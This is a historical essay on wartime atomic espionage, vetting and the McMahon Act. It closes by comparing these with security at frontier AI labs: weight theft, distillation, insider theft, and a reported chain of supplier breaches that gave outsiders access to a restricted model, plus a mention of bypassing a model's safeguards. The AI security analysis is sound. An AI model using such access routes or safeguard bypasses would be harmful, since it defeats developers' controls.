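Making the best partner perfect barely reduces the danger, while bringing the worst partner up to the standard of the middle one halves it. A small cut in one partner's risk lowers the total risk only if all the others keep the secret. The others do so with probability 0.855 (0.95 × 0.90) when the worst partner is the one improved, and 0.54 (0.90 × 0.60) when it is the best. The same improvement therefore lowers the total risk about 1.6 times as much at the worst partner as at the best, so it makes sense to spend money there first unless improvements there cost a good deal more.

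However, removing the worst partner altogether still leaves a 0.15 chance of a leak. This result is the part of the model most relevant to the British Mission, because Hall would still have been at Los Alamos if Groves had sent every British scientist home.

A second leak matters because it can confirm the first, as Hall's information confirmed Fuchs's. Cutting the worst partner's risk to 0.10 reduces the chance of two or more leaks from 0.06 to 0.02.

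The model goes wrong in several ways when applied to real spies. It gives every leak equal weight, so Norwood's papers on metals count as much as Fuchs's account of the bomb. Suppose the best partner has a 5% chance of leaking and the worst has a 40% chance, but a leak from the best would do ten units of damage and a leak from the worst only one. The expected damage is then 0.5 from the best partner and 0.4 from the worst, so the partner least likely to leak would deserve the most attention.

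It also treats each partner as a single unit, but a partner's risk depends on how many people it lets in. If one partner sends 19 people, each with a 1 per cent chance of being a spy, and another employs 300, each with a 0.2 per cent chance, the chance of at least one spy is about 17 per cent in the smaller group and 45 per cent in the larger one. The British at Los Alamos could therefore have been riskier individually without being the likelier source of a leak.

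The assumption of independence is the hardest to accept. The wartime alliance and the shortage of physicists weakened screening in all three countries at once. Gold served as courier for both Fuchs and Greenglass, so his arrest put both at risk. Most importantly, the MED relied on Britain's check of Mission members in place of its own, although the two countries' defences were supposed to be separate, and let Fuchs read American secrets on that basis.

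If the partners' risks rise and fall together, several leaks at once become more likely. In the extreme case, the partner with a risk of 0.10 leaks only when the worst partner does, and the best partner leaks only when both the others do. The chance of any leak then falls from 0.49 to 0.40 because leaks overlap, but the chance of two or more rises from 0.06 to 0.10. That difference is serious for a government worried about confirmation, and the simple formula does not capture it.

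### What if Fuchs had stayed in England?

Without Fuchs, the Soviet Union would still have had Hall's description of the plutonium bomb and Greenglass's sketches. It would have lost a large body of calculations, most of what it knew about gaseous diffusion, and its best means of checking Hall's information. The Joint Committee on Atomic Energy remarked that Greenglass would have been far more important if there had been no Fuchs. That was right in principle, and it applies much more strongly to Hall, who understood the physics.

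Groves and Oppenheimer each thought that Fuchs alone might have advanced the Soviet bomb by as much as a year. Neither estimate allowed for Hall as a substitute. Removing Fuchs would have deprived the Soviets only of what nobody else could supply, so the delay would probably have been shorter than the full value of his information suggests. We can only guess how much shorter, because Soviet intelligence might also have pressed its other sources harder without its best one.

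Suppose that American screening had worked perfectly and Fuchs had still reached Los Alamos. The Soviets would have had a better account of the bomb than Hall could give them, but less reason to trust it. Beria was suspicious of foreign intelligence, so this might have mattered a good deal before Hiroshima. It would have mattered less afterwards, when everyone knew the American bomb worked. Either Fuchs or Hall could give away the basic implosion design, so the project had to stop both men to protect it.

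### What if there had been no British Mission?

Excluding the British would have kept Fuchs away from Los Alamos, but the project would also have lost his colleagues' contributions. Otto Frisch led the joint group that first demonstrated the critical mass of uranium-235, the amount needed to sustain a chain reaction. Geoffrey Taylor, a consultant supplied by Britain, helped with hydrodynamics, the physics of flowing matter, which the designers needed to understand an implosion. Fakley also credits the Mission with giving a closed community second opinions from respected scientists that it could not get elsewhere.

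Britain had also helped the project before the Mission existed. In 1941 Washington's first reaction to the British work was lukewarm. Brown, in his account of Anglo-American nuclear cooperation, quotes Vannevar Bush and James Conant, Roosevelt's chief science advisers, wondering whether the whole effort should continue. The MAUD report and Mark Oliphant, a physicist who toured the United States to publicise it, helped to change that. Excluding the Mission in 1943 would not have undone this, because the Americans already had the report.

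That makes the 1951 committee's evidence harder to use. The committee did not say how long the "material" delay without British and Canadian scientists would have been, or how much of the benefit came from those who arrived after the Quebec Agreement. Groves, who thought the United States could have managed without the British, did not give a figure either. Both views could be correct, since the Americans could have managed without help but finished later.

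Even a short delay would have seemed unacceptable at the time. Henry Stimson, the Secretary of War, had told Groves to save even a single day if he could. A month's delay would have pushed the New Mexico test past the date of the attack on Hiroshima. Nobody in 1943 could have weighed such a delay against a Soviet bomb six years later, and the project's leaders still thought they might be racing Germany. Accepting the British scientists was a sound decision given what they knew.

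Britain would have lost more than the United States if the two had worked separately. A British study had concluded that an independent programme could not produce a bomb in time to affect the war in Europe, and Tube Alloys made little progress by itself. Fuchs would probably have stayed in Birmingham, working on diffusion. He could have given the Soviets British theory but not the design of a working American plant or bomb.

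But Groves could have kept Fuchs out of Los Alamos without rejecting the whole Mission, as Chadwick wanted to do for his own reasons. The laboratory would have lost one of Bethe's most valuable theorists but kept Frisch, Peierls, Taylor and James Tuck, who suggested the explosive lenses. A few direct questions to MI5 in late 1943 might have been enough to justify excluding Fuchs, if MI5 had answered honestly and Groves had thought the answer serious enough to act on.

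Senator Bricker's ban on foreign scientists would have achieved the same result with much more harm to the project. Fuchs, Frisch and Peierls were all refugees whose pasts nobody could fully check, and a rule based on birthplace could not have distinguished Fuchs from the other two. The project would have lost Frisch and Peierls, while Greenglass, Hall and Seborer went on working at Los Alamos.

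## What did the governments change afterwards, and at what cost?

In 1946 the United States passed a law that cut off its allies' access to atomic information, and Britain spent the next twelve years trying to regain it. The law came three years before the FBI identified Fuchs, so his case cannot have prompted it. Britain also rewrote its security clearance rules, partly to satisfy Washington.

### The McMahon Act

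On 1 August 1946, President Truman signed the Atomic Energy Act, commonly called the McMahon Act after Senator Brien McMahon, who had introduced it. It moved the atomic programme from the Army to the civilian Atomic Energy Commission (AEC). Section 10 made all atomic information secret from the moment it existed, and only the Commission could declassify it (Holmes, 2016, *The collapse and resurrection of the Anglo-American nuclear relationship, 1945-1958*). Britain and Canada lost access along with everyone else.

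The British had reason to feel cheated. In September 1944 Roosevelt and Churchill had agreed at Hyde Park, Roosevelt's home, that full collaboration would continue after Japan's defeat unless both governments agreed to end it. In November 1945 Truman and the British and Canadian prime ministers signed a memorandum calling for "full and effective cooperation", as quoted in State Department records. But Roosevelt had never shown the Hyde Park agreement to his advisers, and American officials doubted it was genuine until they found their own copy, which somebody had misfiled.

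The Nunn May affair explains only part of the Act. McMahon introduced his bill on 20 December 1945, two months before May confessed, and the main quarrel was over whether soldiers or civilians should control atomic energy. News of the Canadian spy ring broke while senators were still revising the text, and they turned a section on the "dissemination" of information into one on its "control". Groves was answering a senator's questions about May that March, so the case was on their minds. But American officials had been limiting cooperation with the British since 1942, and by 1946 they had an atomic monopoly to protect. May's spying probably made the law stricter, but Congress might well have stopped the sharing of bomb designs without it.

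The Act could not take back what the British Mission already knew. Fuchs had gone home about a month before Truman signed it.

### FBI investigations

For Americans, the Act replaced the Army's uneven checks with an FBI investigation of everyone who was to see restricted data. Applicants filled in a long questionnaire about their ancestry, education and career, and gave their fingerprints. Investigators then made open inquiries based on the answers. George Koval's lie that his parents were dead would have been much riskier under this system.

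The FBI could not handle all the investigations alone, so in April 1952 Congress gave the Civil Service Commission the job of investigating most contractors' employees and left the FBI with the most sensitive posts. The AEC had continued to accept British clearances, which is how Fuchs could return for a conference in 1947.

### Britain searches its files

Britain still relied on what officials later called negative vetting. MI5 looked up a person's name in its records and inquired further only if it found something. After May's conviction, MI5 reviewed again its information on atomic physicists who were foreign-born or thought to be on the far left. Guy Liddell, MI5's deputy head, wanted informants in every atomic laboratory.

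In March 1948 Prime Minister Attlee announced that the government would keep communists and fascists off secret work. By May, according to Kassimeris and Price, Harwell had dismissed three junior researchers for their communist connections. Fuchs was then running theoretical physics at Harwell, and MI5 had stopped watching him in 1947.

A deeper check on everybody was not feasible. The armed services wanted MI5 to vet 33,000 headquarters staff, and another 360,000 people would have needed vetting if ministers had declared all outlying establishments secret. MI5 could vet at most 2,500 people a week, so the second group alone would have taken nearly three years.

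### Positive vetting

On 5 April 1950, five weeks after Fuchs's conviction, Attlee set up a committee to consider *positive vetting*, an active inquiry into a person's life and loyalties even if the files held nothing against them. The committee reported on 27 October, and ministers accepted its plan on 13 November.

The secret plan covered only posts whose holders would know "the whole of a vital secret process", or the whole of some comparable policy, plan or piece of equipment. Holmes gives the committee's count as 700 to 720 posts, while Kassimeris and Price say about 1,000. Police would discreetly question the person's friends and family without the person's knowledge. The committee had rejected the American system of forms and open police inquiries as "repugnant to British thinking".

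Historians disagree about what pushed ministers into this. Turchetti (2003) argues in *Atomic secrets and governmental lies* that the press campaign over Bruno Pontecorvo's flight fostered the change. Kassimeris and Price think it would have happened anyway, and the dates support this view. The newspapers announced Pontecorvo's disappearance on 21 October, only six days before the committee delivered a report it had been working on for months. The campaign may still have made it harder for ministers to refuse.

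### A common standard

Talks on restoring cooperation had begun in Washington in September 1949. That November, Attlee told the House of Commons that the three governments had made good progress (Hansard, 1949). The governments suspended the talks when Fuchs was arrested. *What's the Context?* argues that his case did not change the fundamentals of atomic cooperation, but there was little cooperation left to damage, and the British lost a promising chance to restore it.

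British officials now feared that every new scandal would give Washington another reason to refuse. Turchetti found that they considered playing down Pontecorvo's case because of the negotiations. In November 1950 an MP, Somerset de Chair, complained of the "unfortunate stress" that the Fuchs and Pontecorvo cases had caused, then suggested a joint security arrangement with the United States and Canada (Hansard (1950)).

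In 1951 the three governments held a conference on atomic security. The British delegation proposed that nobody should see classified atomic information without passing "an open enquiry into his loyalty, character and background". Less than a year earlier, a British committee had called such a system repugnant. Applicants would have to say on a questionnaire whether they had ever belonged to a communist or fascist organisation. Officials would tell them that other people would be questioned about them. The rule covered everyone with access, including people unlikely to learn anything valuable.

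Ministers and officials in London hardly discussed whether to accept the proposal when it came before them that August. The committee on positive vetting gave the reason: "We want the Americans atomic secrets and we won't get them" unless Congress changed the McMahon Act. It added that Congress might not change the law even if Britain did everything asked of it. The committee also warned that the government would find it hard to defend open vetting for atomic staff alone, because "No thinking person" would believe atomic secrets were more vital than those of guided missiles or germ warfare.

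Britain had proposed the plan, so rejecting it would have been awkward. The diplomats Guy Burgess and Donald Maclean had also just disappeared, which made stricter checks easier to defend in public. British ministers had already adopted positive vetting in a limited form, as a secret check on several hundred people. American pressure turned it into an open check that covered far more people.

A common procedure made a British clearance more informative than it had been in 1943, because the Americans would know what questions the British had asked. But the proposal, as Holmes describes it, did not include sharing the answers, so an American official who received a clearance for a particular physicist would still not have known whether MI5 had doubts about him.

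Governments could at least examine one another's security systems in general. Under a parallel agreement between the United States, Britain and France in June 1951, the Tripartite Security Working Group set out common principles and commented on how each country applied them. Its members met in all three capitals in 1952 and visited establishments. Such checks could show whether a government had proper rules and locked its safes, but a short visit was a poor way to judge how well it had investigated any one person.

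The British reforms did not convince the AEC. Its chairman, Gordon Dean, told his advisers that the British were now fully investigating new applicants and had agreed to do the same for existing staff. He still thought exchanges would be very difficult in the political atmosphere.

*U.K. Inquiries on Weapons Effects*, an internal AEC memorandum (McDaniel, 1953), reports that in March 1952 the British sent the Commission a list of questions about the effects of atomic weapons. The Commission's staff wanted to answer and began preparing a paper under an amendment to section 10 that allowed some exchanges. They gave up in late 1952 because the Commission had concluded that it could not certify that British security was comparable to American security. A year later, American officials were still discussing what had happened to the list.

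Holmes thinks accepting the new standards had improved Britain's standing in Washington by 1951. This may be right, but any improvement was not enough to get a list of questions answered.

### What the lost exchange cost

Some contacts continued after the Act. The wartime committee that ran the partnership and the body that bought uranium ore both kept meeting. In December 1947 the three governments met to take a fresh approach to their atomic relations, and according to State Department records, the Americans hoped this would not be a "one-time affair". An informal arrangement the next month allowed exchanges in a few areas, such as health and safety. In return, Britain gave up its right under the Quebec Agreement to be asked before the United States used the bomb.

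Britain also built its own bomb, which it first tested in October 1952. It would probably have wanted one anyway, since Holmes shows that both parties thought Britain needed the weapon to remain a world power. Because of the Act, though, it had to work out again much that the Americans already knew. After August 1949, withholding this information from Britain did little to protect the Nagasaki design, which the Soviet Union had by then tested. Protecting newer American weapons was a better reason for caution.

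The United States also lost possible benefits from working with its allies. In a 1951 paper circulated with *Memorandum by the Executive Secretary of the National Security Council (Lay)*, Dean called the Act ambiguous about sharing and argued that the American programme needed technical exchange with its allies to do its best work. The possible gains he listed included British and Canadian reactors, Canadian methods of purifying uranium, and cooperation on intelligence.

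Dean also warned that cutting off an ally could cause leaks. The United States, Britain and Canada each held information that might help the Soviet Union, and each could publish it by mistake if it did not know what the others were trying to protect. He therefore wanted to tell Britain and Canada, within limits, which American projects a careless publication would endanger. He proposed letting the president approve an exchange after informing the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy and deciding that the exchange would help American security.

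American policy loosened slowly. A new Atomic Energy Act in 1954 permitted more sharing with allies, and in July 1958 the Mutual Defence Agreement restored cooperation with Britain on nuclear weapons design. Congress had amended the law that summer to allow such exchanges only with allies that had already made substantial progress on their own weapons, and Britain had by then tested a hydrogen bomb.

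Better vetting may have been necessary for the agreement, but it was clearly not enough, since Britain had offered it seven years earlier. By 1958 the Americans had less to lose by sharing and more to learn. Holmes argues that the new partnership was lopsided and that Britain lost the independence of its nuclear force. If so, that loss was part of what Britain gave up to be trusted again, though whether the secrets were safe is a separate question.

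### Scientists under suspicion

The harm to individuals is easier to see in Britain than in America because MI5's files on several atomic scientists are now open. Kassimeris and Price used them to trace what happened to Fuchs's friends and colleagues. On 3 February 1950, the day his arrest became public, MI5 applied for warrants to intercept several scientists' communications to see how they reacted. Genia Peierls, whose husband had recruited Fuchs into British atomic research, wrote to him in prison that for years to come other scientists would "be suspected of being involved in this with you".

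Rudolf Peierls was one of them. MI5 thought it unlikely that he had ever spied and believed he was loyal, but it worried about his friends and American opinion. He continued as a consultant at Harwell until 1957, when he learned by letter that "for reasons of administrative convenience" he could no longer see classified papers. He later discovered that the Americans had objected, and he resigned. Harwell asked him back in 1960, and he returned in 1963.

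Herbert Skinner was Fuchs's superior at Harwell, and his wife Erna had been Fuchs's mistress. MI5 reasonably tapped their telephone in September 1949 to learn more about Fuchs. After Fuchs's arrest, it pressed them not to visit Erna's father, who was seriously ill in New York. It kept a file on the couple until at least 1953, though it found nothing incriminating and let Herbert go on advising Harwell.

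Boris Davison, a British subject who had grown up in Russia and whose parents still lived there, lost much more. Time reported that he took over much of Fuchs's hardest mathematical work at Harwell. MI5 intercepted his post for a year and found nothing, but its head, Percy Sillitoe, feared that the Soviets might threaten his parents to make him talk, a risk that existed however loyal he was.

In January 1951 Attlee decided that Davison was too important to lose and personally accepted responsibility for keeping him. He had seen the objections, as Groves had when he made his decision on Oppenheimer. Davison cooperated fully with the investigators, telling them that Soviet police had tried to recruit him as an informer before he left in 1938 and sharing his letters from home. Fuchs, questioned in prison, called him "probably the most trustworthy individual" at Harwell, though Fuchs's own conviction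 for spying made him a poor referee.

Churchill's government was less willing to take the risk. Lord Cherwell, a minister and physicist, recommended easing Davison out with an attractive university post, and Davison moved to Birmingham in August 1953. The *Daily Express* then reported that he had been barred from secret work. Davison was extremely upset and asked the government to vouch for his reliability, but Kassimeris and Price found no evidence that it did. Harwell's security officer wrote "May he now be left in peace" when Davison left for Canada the next year.

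The British measures affected far fewer people than the American purges. Checks at Harwell found some suspicion of communism against eighteen staff and serious doubts about five. In 1964 Parliament heard that the government had moved twelve civil servants and atomic scientists since the Fuchs case because they were born abroad, had relatives in communist countries, or both. These figures leave out people who never applied or whom Harwell never hired. By 1953, according to the *Express*, Harwell would recruit only British-born scientists with British parents. That rule would also have excluded Peierls and Otto Frisch.

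Officials also restricted travel. In July 1951 the British government cancelled the passport of Eric Burhop, an atomic scientist who was about to visit the Soviet Union. He got a new one after promising to consult the Foreign Office before any trip to the Soviet bloc. In the United States, AEC minutes record a plan to ask the Central Intelligence Agency about following Sergio de Benedetti, a physicist with two clearances, around Europe.

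In April 1954 a minister tried to limit the damage by proposing that Britain's new atomic authority should need ministerial consent before dismissing anyone for political associations (Hansard, 1954). But two years later a committee of senior politicians reviewing security in the public services concluded that, where there was doubt about a person's communist connections, officials should "incline in favour of the State rather than the individual".

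### Would positive vetting have stopped the spies?

It would probably have stopped Fuchs if Britain had applied it by the standards of the 1950s, because Max Born and others who had worked with him knew his views. But MI5 had objected to him in 1941 and was overruled. More evidence would have strengthened its case but might not have changed the result. The willingness to reject people over a doubt mattered more than the extra questions.

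Much the same applies to Nunn May. A few interviews would probably have uncovered his party membership, but that was no bar to secret work in 1942, so he could still have gone to Montreal even if a vetting officer had reported it.

Theodore Hall is the hardest case. Positive vetting was a British reform, so he would have been screened under the FBI's version. The standards of 1950 might have kept him out for his left-wing opinions and friends, although he had not yet begun to spy. A rule strict enough to reject Hall at 18 would also have rejected many students who would never have spied.

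Field inquiries could not guarantee that someone was loyal, even when investigators had a long past to examine. The Canadians, who used them to supplement written records, told the British that they rarely added anything. This suggests that most of the effort went into confirming what officials already knew, although such inquiries would have helped with someone like Koval. Ronnie Reed, an MI5 officer, thought the only way to be certain of someone's loyalty was to watch him continuously and intercept his letters and calls, but he called this "impracticable".

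Another weakness of the narrow British scheme of 1950 was that it covered only posts whose holders understood a whole secret process. Officials chose those posts because they wanted to catch another Fuchs or May. The scheme would have left out a secretary like Melita Norwood, and a machinist like David Greenglass if Britain had employed one. The wider scheme of 1951 came closer to covering such people. The British adopted it to please the Americans, though some of the British thought it excessive.

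## How far does frontier AI development resemble the Manhattan Project?

A *frontier developer* is a company that trains AI models at or near the most capable level of the day, such as Anthropic, Google or OpenAI. Like the Manhattan Project, these companies depend on outsiders whom they cannot fully check. But no general commands them, and their most valuable secret is a file that a thief could copy from another continent.

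People who call for a "Manhattan Project for AI" sometimes overestimate how secure the original was. The FBI had agreed not to investigate the project's workers unless the Army asked, and many of the Army's own checks were shallow. Yet *Can the US Prevent AGI from Being Stolen?* (2025), a guest commentary in AI Frontiers, claims that the FBI rigorously checked every one of the nearly 129,000 people who worked on the bomb at the project's peak. The commentary is more useful on AI, where it draws on Sella Nevo, who led a study of the subject at RAND, an American research institute.

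### What there is to steal

A trained AI model's *weights* are the numbers it has learned, stored in a file. During training, software runs huge amounts of data through the model and repeatedly adjusts these numbers until the results improve. Anyone with a copy of the weights and enough computing power can run the model. According to AI Frontiers, the file can take up terabytes (thousands of gigabytes), but someone with unrestricted access could copy it easily.

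In one respect, model weights would be worth more to a thief than the bomb design was to the Soviet Union. Fuchs gave the Soviets the design, but they still had to make the plutonium, which took them until the middle of 1949. A thief who copies the weights can skip the training, which is the expensive part. The thief still needs chips to run the model, but usually far fewer than the developer used to train it.

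To make the next model, a rival with the weights would still need to know how the developer chose its data, organised the computing and fixed what went wrong. *Nuclear Espionage and AI Governance* (2021) sorts this kind of knowledge by how easily a spy can pass it on. Simple, abstract ideas, such as the principle of implosion, are the easiest because they fit into a sentence. Engineering detail takes longer to write down, but Soviet sources supplied about 10,000 pages of technical material, enough to describe whole plants.

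Tacit knowledge, which people have but cannot easily write down, is the hardest to steal. The essay's main example is research "taste", the ability to tell which problems are worth working on. Students learn it slowly from their supervisors. Spies could instead try to move the people who have this knowledge, although Moscow had trouble trusting agents it brought home, such as George Koval and Oscar Seborer. A rival AI company can do this legally by offering a researcher a job.

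The value of stolen ideas depends partly on whether the *scaling hypothesis* is true. This is the view that existing techniques will eventually produce AI that transforms society if developers make their models large enough. If it is true, AI probably has no single idea that, like implosion, opens up a new route, so according to the essay, spying should matter less than if the hypothesis is false.

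This conclusion holds for ideas, but the opposite is true for weights. If size and computing power matter most, a finished model contains the results of all that spending, and a thief who copies it saves more. A developer that expects scaling to continue should therefore worry less about overheard conversations and more about theft of the weights.

In 2021 it was also less obvious that AI would need anything like the Manhattan Project's industrial effort. Developers now train large models on thousands of specialised chips that work together as one machine. The designs of these chips, and the software that coordinates them, are the closest equivalent to the K-25 drawings that Russell McNutt gave to the Soviets.

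| AI secret | Wartime equivalent | How it gets out | What the thief still needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model weights | The design and the plutonium together | One very large file | Chips to run the model |
| Chip and data-centre designs | Plant drawings | Thousands of pages | Factories and engineers |
| Training methods and research ideas | The principle of implosion | A few pages or a conversation | Data, chips and money |
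| Researchers' judgement | A physicist's know-how | Mostly through hiring | Time to build a team |

Theft can also undermine controls on materials. The Allies bought up the world's good uranium ore, but the stolen implosion design made poor ore more useful. Export controls on advanced chips have a similar weakness. Stolen weights reduce the number of chips a rival needs, and stolen chip designs may help it make its own.

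A rival can learn from a model without breaking in. In *distillation*, a developer trains a smaller model to imitate a larger one's answers. OpenAI has suggested that DeepSeek, a Chinese company, used OpenAI's o1 model in this way to build R1. The smaller model copies the larger one's behaviour but has its own weights, although AI Frontiers describes distillation as partly reconstructing the original weights. Researchers have, however, recovered parts of an OpenAI model itself by sending it questions. The bomb had no comparable weakness, since Stalin learned from Hiroshima that it worked but not how to build one.

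### Who has access in late 2026

Access to an AI model can mean permission to send it questions, custody of the machines that hold its weights, or a job on the team that trains it, and the risks of each are very different. Customers who send questions may misuse the answers, but they cannot simply copy the weights.

Rivals sometimes have the first kind of access. In April 2026 Anthropic decided not to release Claude Mythos Preview to the public because the model was unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws. Instead, it offered the model to selected organisations through Project Glasswing so that they could repair their own systems. According to IBTimes UK's *Reporters Debunk Anthropic Mythos NSA Breach Claims*, the first partners included Amazon, Apple, Google, Microsoft and Nvidia, and by late May the project had about 200 organisations in 15 countries. They paid for the amount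 of text the model processed, which is how companies normally sell the use of a model without handing over its weights.

Among these partners, Google also makes models that compete with Anthropic's, and TechSpot's *Anthropic's Mythos AI reportedly cracked NSA classified systems in hours* describes Amazon as both a major investor in Anthropic and a competitor. Britain was in a similar position in 1943, when it was helping to build the American bomb while hoping to build its own.

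Many developers train and run their models on computers rented from cloud companies. Those companies' staff look after the machines that hold the weights, so they can be a risk even if they do not understand the models. If a data centre is abroad, the developer also has to consider its local staff and the host government.

Contractors do other parts of the work. Some recruit people to write and grade answers used in training, and others test models for dangerous abilities. They may learn a good deal about a developer's plans and systems without seeing its models' weights.

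Governments also test models. In June President Trump signed an order setting up a voluntary framework for federal agencies to examine the most advanced ones for up to a month before release, according to Associated Press' *Anthropic’s Mythos model found vulnerabilities in classified US government systems, official says* (2026). As the headline indicates, the government had also used Mythos on its classified systems, so the government and the developer were each trusting the other with something valuable.

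In September, according to the news agency ANI, Anthropic committed to embedded third-party evaluators, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, pledged to match it. Giving evaluators more access is likely to improve their evaluations, but it also increases the damage a dishonest evaluator could do. Los Alamos had the same problem with the British Mission. It valued the mission's second opinions, but Fuchs, one of the people giving them, was a Soviet spy.

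Governments can also take access away. On 12 June the Trump administration ordered Anthropic to stop foreign nationals from using its newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Because Anthropic could not check the nationality of so many users, it switched the models off for all customers. TechSpot reports that Anthropic's foreign employees lost access too, at 90 minutes' notice.

Amazon had told the government about a way to bypass Fable 5's safeguards, and the order was a response to that, not to any known spying. Still, it sorted people by nationality, as Harwell's recruitment rule had by 1953. Applying such a rule to hiring would greatly harm frontier developers, because nearly half of the world's top AI researchers originally came from China, by one measure that AI Frontiers cites.

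### The engineer who took the plant drawings

The best-documented recent theft of AI secrets involved an insider. Linwei Ding, a Chinese national, moved to the United States in 2010 to study and joined Google as a software engineer in May 2019. On 21 May 2022 he began uploading confidential files to a personal account on Google's cloud service, and he continued for about a year.

NDTV Profit's *Who Is Linwei Ding?* reports that, according to prosecutors, the files Ding took described Google's custom AI chips, its systems built from graphics chips, the software that made thousands of chips work together, and a networking component. Counts of the files range from more than 500 to more than 1,000, and the trial evidence covered more than 2,000 pages. The information was for building an AI supercomputer, and the charges did not concern the weights of any model.

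Around June 2022, Ding was discussing a job as chief technology officer of Rongshu, a Chinese start-up, and in 2023 he founded his own company in China, Zhisuan. Mint's *500 secret AI files and a China startup* quotes a document he circulated that November, which mentioned Google's computing platform and added, "we just need to replicate and upgrade it". He did not tell Google about either company. According to prosecutors, he had an intern use his identification card while he was in China to make it look as if he was at the office.

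In January 2026 a jury in San Francisco convicted Ding of seven counts of economic espionage and seven of stealing trade secrets. An FBI official called it the first conviction for AI-related economic espionage, as reported in The Indian Express' *Ex-Google engineer convicted in US for stealing AI secrets for Chinese company* (2026). On 20 August the judge, Vince Chhabria, threw out all seven espionage counts but kept the trade-secret counts, according to Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026). He found too little evidence that Ding knew or intended that the thefts would benefit the Chinese government.

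This is partly because the judge was concerned with Ding's state of mind between May 2022 and April 2023, and Ding applied to a Chinese government programme for attracting overseas experts only later in 2023. The application shows that he was willing to seek official support by then, but it is much weaker evidence of what he wanted when he copied the files.

On 1 September Chhabria sentenced Ding to one day less than a year in prison, calling the thefts "systematic" and "brazen". The sentence exceeded the standard range of zero to six months. Ding is appealing (MLex, *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*). In October the State Department imposed sanctions on five entities in his business network (Hess, 2026, *US sanctions five Chinese entities over trade secret theft*).

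Ding took roughly what McNutt took, but for different reasons. McNutt was part of Julius Rosenberg's Soviet network, while the evidence against Ding proves only that he stole from his employer, apparently to advance his business career. *Nuclear Espionage and AI Governance* predicted in 2021 that money would matter more in AI than it had in the atomic project, because most of the secrets belong to companies and the penalties are lower. For comparison, the atomic spy Alan Nunn May received ten years for passing on two tiny samples and a report. Ding's case fits both parts of the prediction.

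A background check when Google hired Ding would probably not have helped, since he started copying files three years later. Theodore Hall likewise had not begun to spy when Los Alamos hired him.

### Getting in through a supplier

The reported access to Mythos shows that an outsider may need little from any one supplier. On 21 April 2026 Bloomberg reported that a few members of a private online forum had been using the model since the day Anthropic announced the model's limited release. Arab News' *Anthropic’s Mythos model accessed by unauthorized users, Bloomberg News reports* (2026) adds that they had not used it for hacking. According to CBS News' *Anthropic investigating possible breach of its Mythos AI model*, Anthropic confirmed the next day that it was investigating a report of unauthorised access through a supplier's systems. It had found no sign that anyone had entered its own systems.

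The Next Web reports that the group gave Bloomberg screenshots and a live demonstration, and that someone working for an Anthropic contractor appears to have been involved. According to Tom's Hardware's *How a cavalcade of blunders gave unauthorized users access to Claude Mythos*, the group guessed the model's online address. An earlier breach at Mercor, a company that recruits people to give feedback on AI systems, had revealed to the group how Anthropic named its models.

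Mercor had lost its data through yet another supplier, when attackers got in through LiteLLM, a free software tool that Mercor used. If these accounts are right, a flaw in LiteLLM exposed Mercor's files, the files revealed Anthropic's naming habits, and that knowledge, together with a contractor's account, gave access to Mythos. The people responsible for each of these weak points would not have seen it as a way into Mythos.

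The group gained the use of a restricted model, which is much less serious than taking its weights, because Anthropic could cut the group off once it identified the accounts. Much of the story also depends on Bloomberg's sources, since Anthropic confirmed only that it was investigating. But the breach at Mercor affected more than one developer. Meta also used the company and paused its contracts, so two rivals that would never have shown each other their plans depended on the same supplier's security. Harry Gold was a similar shared weakness for the wartime partners, though he worked for the Soviets.

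A test of Anthropic's security in October 2026 also went through outside software. Anthropic runs a programme that pays outsiders to find weaknesses, and one participant was Cathedral, a security start-up founded by former staff of DOGE, the US government's cost-cutting body. According to UA.News' *Cathedral startup gained access to Anthropic data in under 12 hours*, Cathedral's researchers used AI agents to get into business software Anthropic had bought from other companies. In less than 12 hours they found paths to meeting transcripts, salaries, job offers and internal messages about advanced models.

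According to Inc. Russia, Anthropic said the researchers had reached a limited set of sales, personnel and IT systems, but not customers' messages, program code or weights. The company said its monitoring had detected some of the activity before Cathedral reported it, and that it closed the access the same day. It also accused Cathedral of exaggerating the danger to national security and breaking the programme's rules.

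Both companies have an interest in how the test looks, since Cathedral sells security services and Anthropic has a reputation to protect. But they agree on the most important point, that Cathedral got in through other companies' business software. Anthropic adds that Cathedral had first spent several days trying and failing to break into Anthropic's own software. Alex Stamos, the security chief of another AI company, Cognition, reviewed the findings and called them serious. He had sided with Anthropic in June over the safeguards on Fable 5, which makes his criticism somewhat more credible.

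The test also suggests that a developer can protect its weights better than its ideas. Researchers have to discuss their work, and an intruder who reads their messages may learn what they are trying and which attempts have failed. Victor Weisskopf thought Fuchs could help the Soviets most by telling them which lines of research to ignore.

AI companies may also still face old-fashioned eavesdropping. *Стартъп на бивши служители на Мъск проби защитата на Anthropic*, an article about the Cathedral test in the Bulgarian newspaper 24 Chasa, mentions that a Saudi national was arrested in October, accused of bugging an OpenAI conference room in San Francisco that an executive used. The article covers the allegation in a single sentence, and the arrest doesn't prove that he did it or that he was working for a government.

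### Rivals without a general

General Groves could have a suspect dismissed, drafted or followed anywhere in the project, but nobody has that power over the AI industry. Each developer judges its own staff, and an engineer who leaves one company under suspicion can apply to another that may not know about the suspicion. On the other hand, no single official's mistake can expose every laboratory, as the MED's did when it accepted Britain's assurance about the whole British Mission.

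Competition also compartmentalizes secrets more effectively than Groves's rules did. An engineer at Google has no official reason to know how Anthropic trains its models, whereas May could visit Chicago because the partners had agreed to share their work. But companies in a hurry may put off security work that would slow them down, and they have commercial reasons not to disclose a breach.

Competition also creates a different weakest-link problem. The wartime partners shared one secret, whereas today's developers hold separate secrets that can substitute for one another. If several companies have models of similar ability, a thief who wants a capable model can target the company with the worst security, just as a spy could target the least secure wartime partner.

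Theft between rivals could also make AI more dangerous. *Nuclear Espionage and AI Governance* describes a mathematical model by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman in which competitors choose between speed and safety. When they know about one another's progress, the risk is greatest if they are hostile and the leader is only slightly ahead. Spying tends to increase hostility and shrink the lead. But in a later model by Eoghan Stafford, Robert Trager and Allan Dafoe, a competitor that is far behind may take desperate risks, so catching up could make it more careful. Hostility increases the risk in both models, so the essay's conclusion that spying would probably do harm is reasonable, though far from proven.

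### Theft without a spy

Frontier AI secrets can be stolen remotely, which favours the thief more than any other difference from the Manhattan Project. Fuchs spent months at Los Alamos with nobody to give his information to. A hacker doesn't need a courier, and vetting a developer's staff does nothing to stop somebody who has never worked there.

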